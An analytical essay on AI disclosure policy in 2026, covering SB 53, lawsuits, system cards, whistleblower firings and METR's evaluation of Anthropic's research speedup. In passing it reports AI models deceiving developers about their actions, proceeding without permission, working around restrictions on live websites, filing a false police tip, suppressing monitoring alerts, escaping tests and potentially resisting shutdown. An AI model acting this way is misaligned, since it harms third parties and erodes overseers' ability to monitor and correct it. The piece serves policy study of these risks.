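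Bonta's two claims rest on older laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, a tiny fraction of SB 53's maximum. If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits and change its practices, which could cost far more. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) criticizes the federal government for handling AI with laws written for other purposes, and the criticism applies to this suit too.

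California's complaint against OpenAI cites the company's own publications as evidence. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta cited the company's October disclosure that its internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts, and a research report that found more capable models harder to supervise. Bonta's central accusation is that OpenAI misled people with assurances about safety, and the best protection against that is to make fewer reassuring claims. A cautious lawyer might still conclude that OpenAI should have published less. The effect on disclosure will depend on which lesson companies draw and whether the state wins.

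### Whether transparency is enough

Supporters and critics of SB 53 can both cite evidence from its first year. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's comparison of the three state laws, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) objects that SB 53 mostly makes companies disclose what they intend to do, while dealing with catastrophic risk requires proof that they have done it.

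Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) take a position closer to Bailey's in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice. They argue that governments can lock in bad rules if they act early and leave people exposed if they act late. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence for better rules later. The researchers also want California to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents and to build its capacity to check companies' claims. Several people who worked on the report have since joined AI companies or California's government.

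The evidence for better rules has so far come mainly from accidents that companies chose to disclose. This is a weakness in a law meant to gather evidence, but it would be easy to fix by lowering the threshold for a reportable incident.

California may soon go further. In September 2026, Newsom signed two laws that set standards for private AI auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarizes recommendations that his administration published on November 18. They would require outside testing during training, development and deployment, widen incident reporting, and let the state order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to design more powerful AI. The summary mentions no permit, but these changes would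 give developers more to lose from a bad test result.

### What the transparency index found

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the longest-running attempt to measure how much AI companies disclose. Researchers at Stanford and other universities give a company one point for each of 100 indicators it meets, such as revealing the sources of its training data or the results of its risk evaluations.

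The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024. It fell to 40 in the latest edition, from December 2025, according to Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025). IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney, an image-generation company, each scored 14. Stanford HAI reports that neither xAI nor Midjourney disclosed anything about its training data, its models' risks or what it does to reduce them.

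Part of the decline comes from changes in the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) replaced some indicators, made others harder to meet and added four companies, including xAI and Midjourney. Excluding those two would raise the average only to about 45 for the remaining 11 companies. The new companies therefore explain some of the drop, and the harder indicators probably explain more, though exactly how much is unknown.

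*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* also found that the large frontier developers ranked in the middle. The researchers suggest that these companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a low score but gain little from a high one. This fits the economic theory fairly well, since customers don't seem to punish a company much for saying nothing about its training data.

The index appeared weeks before SB 53 took effect, so it measures voluntary disclosure rather than the law's effects. The next edition will be a limited test of the law. SB 53 could improve scores on risk, but most of the index covers subjects the law doesn't address, including data, computing power and environmental impact.

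### System cards before and after June 2026

In 2025, developers sometimes published system cards late or not at all. Google released an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published the model's first card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a card because it didn't consider it a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a card in August. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish its risk assessment by the time it releases a covered model.

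The timing of developers' publications is easier to check than their content. No systematic study of system cards seems to cover the months after June 2026, when the government used export controls against Anthropic and held back OpenAI's GPT-5.6. If developers had learned from these actions to disclose less, their later publications should contain fewer alarming findings about hacking.

OpenAI publicly rated GPT-6 Astra "critical" for hacking in September, after placing GPT-5.6 below that level in June. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that the company at first gave access only to businesses so that they could fix weaknesses. OpenAI had published a separate article on critical capabilities and safeguards two days before the release.

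Less than a month later, OpenAI announced that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done, and that it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. SB 53 requires a report only when a developer gives outsiders access to a model, so OpenAI could have dropped this one without a public explanation. Its account of the failure was frank, though it may have had commercial reasons to explain the gap in its releases, and Sam Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business.

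Disclosures about biological risk offer a rough comparison, because the government's actions in June were about hacking. In 2025 both Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as reaching the lower of the company's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher one. Developers were therefore still publishing unwelcome conclusions about both hacking and biological risks after June.

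These examples count against the idea that the June restrictions silenced developers. But timing alone does not show cause, and other things changed in the same months. Models became better at hacking, SB 53 was in its first year, and the July break-in drew more attention to safety. Developers may also have published more alarming results only because there were more to report.

### Anthropic's unintended actions on real websites

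Anthropic made another voluntary disclosure on October 9, 2026. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

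A minor case drew the most attention. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably wasted little time. According to Fortune, the police objected mainly to the two months Anthropic took to detect and report it, calling the delay "unacceptable".

SB 53 would hardly have helped. Nobody died or was injured, so Anthropic probably didn't have to report the incident. Even if the law had covered it, the 15-day deadline starts only when the developer discovers an incident, as does New York's 72-hour deadline. A company that monitors its models poorly discovers incidents late, so a reporting deadline needs a duty to monitor alongside it, as OpenAI had proposed in August.

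The police department, unlike the public, needed to know quickly that one particular tip was false, so an annual anonymized summary from a state agency would have been useless to it. None of the SB 53 provisions described above requires a developer to warn an organization that its model has affected.

Anthropic's report is good evidence that a leading developer will sometimes publish embarrassing facts when no law requires it. It is weaker evidence about disclosure in general, because some of the affected organizations could have noticed the activity and disclosed it first, as Hugging Face did in July.

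### xAI's challenge to the training-data law

California's AB 2013, which took effect on the same day as SB 53, requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. Mondaq's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* lists 12 required items, including the sources or owners of the datasets, their approximate size, and whether they contain copyrighted or personal information. The law doesn't specify how detailed the summary must be, and it has no general exemption for trade secrets.

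xAI sued California in federal court in the last days of December 2025. It argued that its choice of data is a valuable trade secret, and that forcing it to publish the secret amounts to taking its property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids. It also argued that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak, and that the phrase "high-level summary" is too vague to obey. In March 2026 a judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. The refusal left the law in force without settling whether it is constitutional.

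The vagueness that xAI complains about weakens its trade-secret argument. If a developer can satisfy the law by naming broad types of data, it doesn't have to reveal the details that competitors want. The EU also requires a public summary of training data, so a company that sells its models there will struggle to argue that every such summary destroys its business. A more detailed law would be clearer but would give developers a stronger trade-secret objection.

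Courts usually let governments require businesses to state plain facts about their products, but they are stricter when a law makes a company express opinions on a disputed subject. In 2024 a federal appeals court sided with the social network X against a California law that made social media companies report how they define and handle hate speech and disinformation. The list of datasets required by AB 2013 looks like plain fact. SB 53 could be easier to challenge on speech grounds because it makes a developer explain how it judges the risk of a catastrophe, although it has a stronger defense against trade-secret claims because it allows redactions.

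A permit regime might be easier to defend in court. *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) concerned a law that required pesticide makers to submit safety data, some of it secret, to register their products. The Supreme Court held that disclosing the data was not a taking if the company knew when it applied that the government might disclose it, because the company had accepted that condition in exchange for the right to sell. But in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court refused to extend this reasoning to raisin growers who had been required to give the government part of their crop. It explained that selling raisins is not a special government benefit, and that raisins, unlike pesticides, are not dangerous. A state that wanted to publish developers' test results as a condition of approval would have to persuade a court that frontier models are more like pesticides than raisins.

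## What executives, employees and outside evaluators say

Reporting laws cover only a few documents. Much of what outsiders know about frontier AI comes from chief executives, employees and the evaluators whom companies let in, most of whom have no legal duty to say anything. If developers needed permits, a regulator could treat what these people say as evidence for or against a model. The United States has no permit law yet, so we can only infer how people would speak under one from how they speak now.

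### From licensing to a slowdown

Sam Altman asked Congress for a licensing agency in May 2023. On May 8, 2025, he told a different Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI. In September 2026, he backed a slowdown.

In a September 12 essay, Dario Amodei urged AI companies to improve their models more slowly and let outside evaluators in. He warned that without a slowdown, AI could be capable within six to 12 months of leading a swarm of agents that takes over the entire internet, according to Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'*. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (which many reports still call xAI) publicly agreed the same day. President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

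Altman did not return to his 2023 position, though. The Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) quotes him as welcoming a federal framework with "consistent safety requirements" and adding that companies need not wait for legislation to begin. Such a framework could exist without model approvals. Amodei went further in November and asked Congress to let authorities block dangerous models, which is much closer to a permit regime.

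### Whether the warnings are sincere

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that Anthropic was frightening people to get rules that suited it. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, disagreed, drawing on long experience of covering companies to judge that Clark and Amodei weren't faking their fears. Other skeptics suspect that the warnings are marketing, because calling a product dangerous also implies that it is powerful.

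Altman's record fits the charge of seeking favorable rules better than Amodei's does. In 2023 OpenAI was well ahead, and a licensing requirement would have slowed the companies trying to catch up. By 2025 it had strong competitors, and waiting for approval would have slowed OpenAI itself. But senators were worried about AI in 2023, while the 2025 hearing was about staying ahead of China, so Altman may have been adjusting to politics more than to OpenAI's market position. The public record doesn't show which mattered more.

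Amodei's proposals would bind Anthropic as well as its competitors, and Anthropic has been on bad terms with the administration that reviews its models. If the warnings are a lobbying strategy, it has gone badly so far. Still, Anthropic's draft bill would let only courts halt a model, and only on narrow grounds. Those terms are easy on developers, though someone at Anthropic could prefer them and still be sincerely afraid of AI.

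The best evidence against Anthropic's sincerity is that it kept speeding up. It was developing its models about twice as fast as a year earlier while Amodei was asking everyone to slow down, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. But someone who believes that slowing down alone would only give the lead to a less careful competitor might speed up too. This explanation is consistent but also convenient, because a promise to slow down if everyone else does requires nothing of Anthropic until everyone else agrees. Liron Shapira, an AI safety commentator whom Albergotti cites, accepts that Anthropic's employees are genuinely worried but calls the company hypocritical because its work makes building AI acceptable for others.

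The executives probably believe their warnings, and their interests probably shape which remedies they support. Neither the marketing theory nor the lobbying theory explains why Anthropic would let outsiders study its research and then publish an unflattering conclusion in the month it planned to sell shares.

Under a permit regime, an executive's public warning could complicate the company's application. Amodei, for example, has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%. A regulator would want to know how that estimate fits with the company's safety case, and opponents could quote it in court, as California has already done with OpenAI's publications. Executives would probably keep making general warnings about the industry, since no single application depends on them, but have lawyers review anything about a particular model. The public would then lose the more useful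 statements about particular models, such as Anthropic's announcement in April that Mythos was unusually good at hacking.

### What Anthropic tells investors

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a document with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) describing its business and its risks. Investors can sue the company if the document misstates or leaves out an important fact, generally without proving that anyone meant to deceive them.

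Reuters saw a draft of Anthropic's filing in the fall of 2026. According to an op-ed on Common Dreams, Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and of models that could resist shutdown, conceal information or behave in ways resembling blackmail. These warnings were much the same as those Amodei was giving the public. If the public warnings were only for show, one would expect a calmer tone in the filing, since it can lead to lawsuits.

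The draft prospectus shows that Anthropic thought an AI catastrophe was worth mentioning, but not that it considered one likely. Companies get into trouble under securities law much more often for omitting risks than for being too cautious, so their lawyers list every risk they can think of.

Commitments and plans are more informative. Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade. About 80% of that is non-cancellable, so it would owe roughly $414 billion even if it stopped developing new models. It could use much of that capacity to run existing models for customers, so a slowdown wouldn't waste all of it. But the draft also reportedly describes a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of product launches as inherent to staying at the frontier. Investors who read that will expect Anthropic to keep launching models unless something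 forces it to stop.

Securities law can also push companies to disclose past incidents. In 2023 a federal appeals court let investors sue Facebook for describing the misuse of its users' data as something that might happen when it already had. Under that reasoning, a developer that says its models "could" escape a test should disclose any escapes that have already happened. California's reporting law doesn't cover most such escapes, so investors may have a stronger claim to this information than the public does.

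Listing more dangers in a prospectus protects a developer from lawsuits, but listing them in a permit application would give the regulator reasons to refuse the permit. A developer that wrote both documents would have to explain any differences, as drug companies must when the FDA publishes a rejection letter. This would probably make both documents more accurate, if the regulator published enough of the application for investors to compare them.

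Legal review does not necessarily stop executives from speaking frankly. Securities law limits how a company may promote itself before selling shares, but Anthropic's executives still discussed the dangers and the speed of their research while those limits applied. Nobody outside the company knows what the lawyers removed from their statements.

The SEC can delay a share offering, but it can't block one on the grounds that the business is dangerous. The Common Dreams op-ed therefore proposes that Congress require a federal license before any frontier developer sells shares, with independent evaluation, a power to pause training, and insurance in proportion to the possible harm. This would give the regulator strong leverage over companies that need new investors but none over a developer with enough private money, so the op-ed also proposes licensing the frontier work of companies already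 on the stock market, such as Microsoft and Meta.

### When competitors agree to slow down

Six days after Amodei's essay, four paying chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court in California, on behalf of all such subscribers in the country. They argue that the executives' statements of September 12 amounted to an illegal agreement to slow AI development, which would make subscriptions less valuable. Huamani (2026), in a longer version of the Associated Press report on the suit, adds that the plaintiffs trace the coordination to July, when senior employees of several developers signed a statement that acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. The plaintiffs don't object to a company deciding by itself to slow down for safety, only to companies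 agreeing to do so.

The plaintiffs have to prove an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court threw out a case against telephone companies because the customers had alleged little more than similar behavior. Four rivals endorsing the same proposal within a day look more coordinated than that. But the plaintiffs will find it hard to show what subscribers lost, since Anthropic, at least, was speeding up. The July statement probably won't help them much either, because courts protect competitors who jointly ask the government for a rule, even one that would reduce competition.

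If the court found an agreement, safety would be a poor defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court answered that only Congress, not an industry, can decide that competition itself is too dangerous.

Amodei had anticipated the problem. In his essay, he asked the government to mediate talks between the companies or "at least enable" them by issuing a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations. Altman replied that the work could begin without one. The two may have had different conversations in mind. Without a waiver, Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google had already started to draft a common scale for jailbreaks. An agreement on how fast to release models restricts what companies sell, but warning a competitor about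 a way models escape from tests does not.

In November 2026 the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published antitrust experts' views in *AI & Antitrust*. Most opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance seems enough for sharing test results and accident reports. It would do little for a joint slowdown, because it doesn't stop customers from suing.

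A permit regime would make some of these conversations between developers unnecessary. A company could hold back a model because the regulator hadn't approved it, without making any agreement with its competitors. The regulator would also see every developer's accidents and could warn the others. But the companies would still have a reason to meet, because they would all want a say in which tests the regulator uses. The law protects joint lobbying for weak tests as well as for strict ones.

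### Employees who want a slowdown

Some employees have called for stricter limits than their chief executives have. Two endorsed the bill from Sanders and Casar, according to Cappelletti (2026) in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that people "shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was not speaking for the company, considered an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path.

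Jasmine Wang, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, counted 1,386 signatures on a petition asking the US government to pace AI development, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. She guessed that this was 8 to 10% of all employees at frontier developers, which would put the total workforce at about 14,000 to 17,000. The count shows that more than a few dissidents are worried. The views of the other 90% or so are unclear, since they may disagree, may not have seen the petition or may not want to sign anything their employer can read.

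Before October 2026, OpenAI's researchers could be blunt in public. Mikita Balesni wrote that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. Tomek Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and very happy to be allowed to say so.

A regulator deciding on a particular model shouldn't give much weight to one engineer's estimate of the risk of extinction, but should take seriously a researcher's statement that the model has become harder to monitor, as Korbak said of OpenAI's Astra. Under a permit system, such a post could delay a product worth billions of dollars. Developers would probably tighten their rules on the statements a regulator most needs, unless the permit law protected the people who make them.

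### Whom the law protects

California's SB 53 already protects some whistleblowers. A frontier developer may not punish an employee for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53. Large developers must also let employees report anonymously inside the company and keep them updated on the report.

The law's protection for employees who report dangers has three important gaps. It covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, so contractors and engineers on other teams who find a problem by accident can't rely on it. The danger has to be catastrophic, a term the law defines narrowly. And the employee has to report it to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, which excludes outside evaluators, journalists and the public.

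European whistleblower protections are wider. The AI Act brings reports of violations under a 2019 EU directive, which also protects people who go public when official channels have failed or the danger to the public is imminent. In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill in May 2025 to protect AI employees nationwide who blow the whistle.

Securities law covers some of what AI law leaves out. Anyone who thinks a company has misled its investors can report it to the SEC, which pays informants 10 to 30% of the money it collects in large cases and forbids confidentiality agreements that impede such reports. A false statement about a model's dangers in a prospectus could break securities law even if it broke no AI law. Anthropic's employees may therefore gain more as whistleblowers from the company's share offering than from SB 53.

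A permit law could go further by allowing all employees and contractors to report lawfully to the regulator and any evaluator it has approved. Reports would then reach people who understand them and can act before a release. The law would have to protect people whose good-faith reports turn out to be wrong, because an employee usually sees only part of the evidence.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

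Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired Korbak, Balesni and Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR, the nonprofit evaluator that investigated the break-in at Hugging Face and published a detailed report on it in late August.

The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) gives the researchers' side. Korbak wrote that OpenAI's head of safety called a meeting to say the company no longer trusted Korbak, and a guard then took Korbak's badge. The only reason OpenAI gave was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and it provided no details and nothing in writing. Korbak said that "talking to METR was my job" and suspected the real reason was months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' thinking.

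Balesni reported hearing that the problem was talking too much with outside safety organizations. Balesni understood this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property and denied it. According to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, and the researchers' letter says Balesni removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

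OpenAI said in a statement published on October 9 that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It also described a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers' letter covers, and said it had never fired anyone for raising concerns. ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) reproduces the statement, in which OpenAI also promised to finish its contracts with outside safety assessors within weeks.

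The two accounts are partly compatible. The researchers may have broken company policy by giving METR information they thought it needed to do its work. Since OpenAI hasn't said what the information was, outsiders can't judge whether dismissing them was reasonable. The company has a fair reason not to discuss individual employees in public, but staying silent also lets it avoid defending its decision.

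In an earlier case, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner later said the supposed leak was a document on safety and security shared with three outside researchers for comments. Two disputed cases aren't much of a pattern, but both were about what a researcher may show to outside experts.

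The three researchers feared that the dismissals had frightened their former colleagues. Mowshowitz noticed that current OpenAI staff offered no comment, which is consistent with that fear, but people also stay silent about a colleague's dismissal for ordinary reasons. Nobody has measured whether employees now tell evaluators less.

SB 53 would probably not have protected the conversations with METR, because METR is neither a public authority nor part of OpenAI. It might have protected Korbak's internal warnings if they described a specific danger of catastrophe. A permit regime could remove this uncertainty by specifying in advance what an evaluator may ask for. Staff who answered would then be fulfilling a legal duty, and a company that fired one of them would have to justify the firing to the authority that decides whether to permit its next model.

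### What METR found at Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It received benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing, internal surveys, and about 15 interviews with key staff. It did not request or receive direct access to the unreleased models. It then wrote a report of about 100 pages and published a shorter version on November 5.

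METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably getting better at well-specified tasks at around double the pace of the period between March 2024 and October 2025, though the METR team was not unanimous. Mowshowitz quotes the main figures in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds others that show how uncertain those figures are.

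| What it measures | Speed compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it) |
| Growth in a combined benchmark score since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same score under other assumptions about how hard the tasks are | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Staff's own estimates of their productivity with AI, compared with working without it | About 12 times |

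The last figure comes from informal polls in which employees voted with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. A researcher who writes code 12 times faster still has to wait for training runs to finish. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused Anthropic's speedup. It subjectively estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration, but Anthropic's own staff didn't agree on the share. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further within a year, but warned that it might have missed one.

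Readers can't check much of the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report says Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose only that there were redactions and whether its conclusions depended on them. Anthropic said the information it removed was confidential and could help other developers go faster.

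Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but thought the company had made the right call. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports the argument that the details are commercially sensitive and could give competitors a roadmap, worsening the risks that worry METR. The concern about a roadmap is a good reason for redaction if the evidence names the techniques responsible. But any company would give the same reason to hide a commercial advantage, and only someone who has seen the redacted passages can tell how much of the redaction serves each purpose.

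How much companies disclose seems to depend heavily on the subject. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a study of whether AI agents might act against their developers. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions apart from what the report points out. Companies appear more willing to show that a model might misbehave than to show how they build the next one, although two studies with different terms aren't enough to prove this.

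### The August risk report

METR also compared the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic issued in August. In the public version, Anthropic reported a significant speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

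The public sentence was literally true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but most readers would have imagined something well short of a doubling. METR thought "roughly 2" would have been more informative, and concluded that the public report as a whole understated the acceleration. Economic theory predicts this kind of wording from a company that is free to choose its phrasing but not allowed to lie.

The understatement mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets thresholds for acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its mid-July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On November 10, five days after the review appeared, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold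 for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. METR's work may have hastened the statement, but McCandlish had already promised one when the review came out.

In May, METR (2026) had also criticized an earlier Anthropic report, from February, for not adequately supporting its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. The report relied on a small staff survey, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because of evidence from elsewhere. Assessing a company's reasons separately from its conclusion helps a regulator, who has to know whether the next safety case will hold up without outside evidence.

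### Access by invitation

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free use of their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. But it depended on Anthropic for access. Anthropic invited METR in, could refuse individual requests, and withheld some information it considered too sensitive. An evaluator that wants to be invited again has a reason to soften its criticism. METR's published criticism suggests that it hasn't done so, and Anthropic deserves credit for leaving the criticism in. But a company that expected worse findings could have chosen not to invite an evaluator.

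A permit law could guarantee evaluators access and require that their full report go to the regulator. Officials would then see the evidence even if it was not published, and someone other than the developer would decide what the public may read. The techniques behind the acceleration might well stay secret, but that would no longer be Anthropic's decision alone. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the full report, which would give officials the evidence in this one case.

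Evaluators with guaranteed access may still not get frank answers. Anthropic's researchers spoke to METR when no release depended on the result. If a high estimate of acceleration could delay the next model, some of them would probably speak more guardedly, and managers might stop running emoji polls about productivity. Evaluators would then have to rely more on records the company keeps for its own use, such as computing logs and benchmark scores, which are harder to tailor to an audience.
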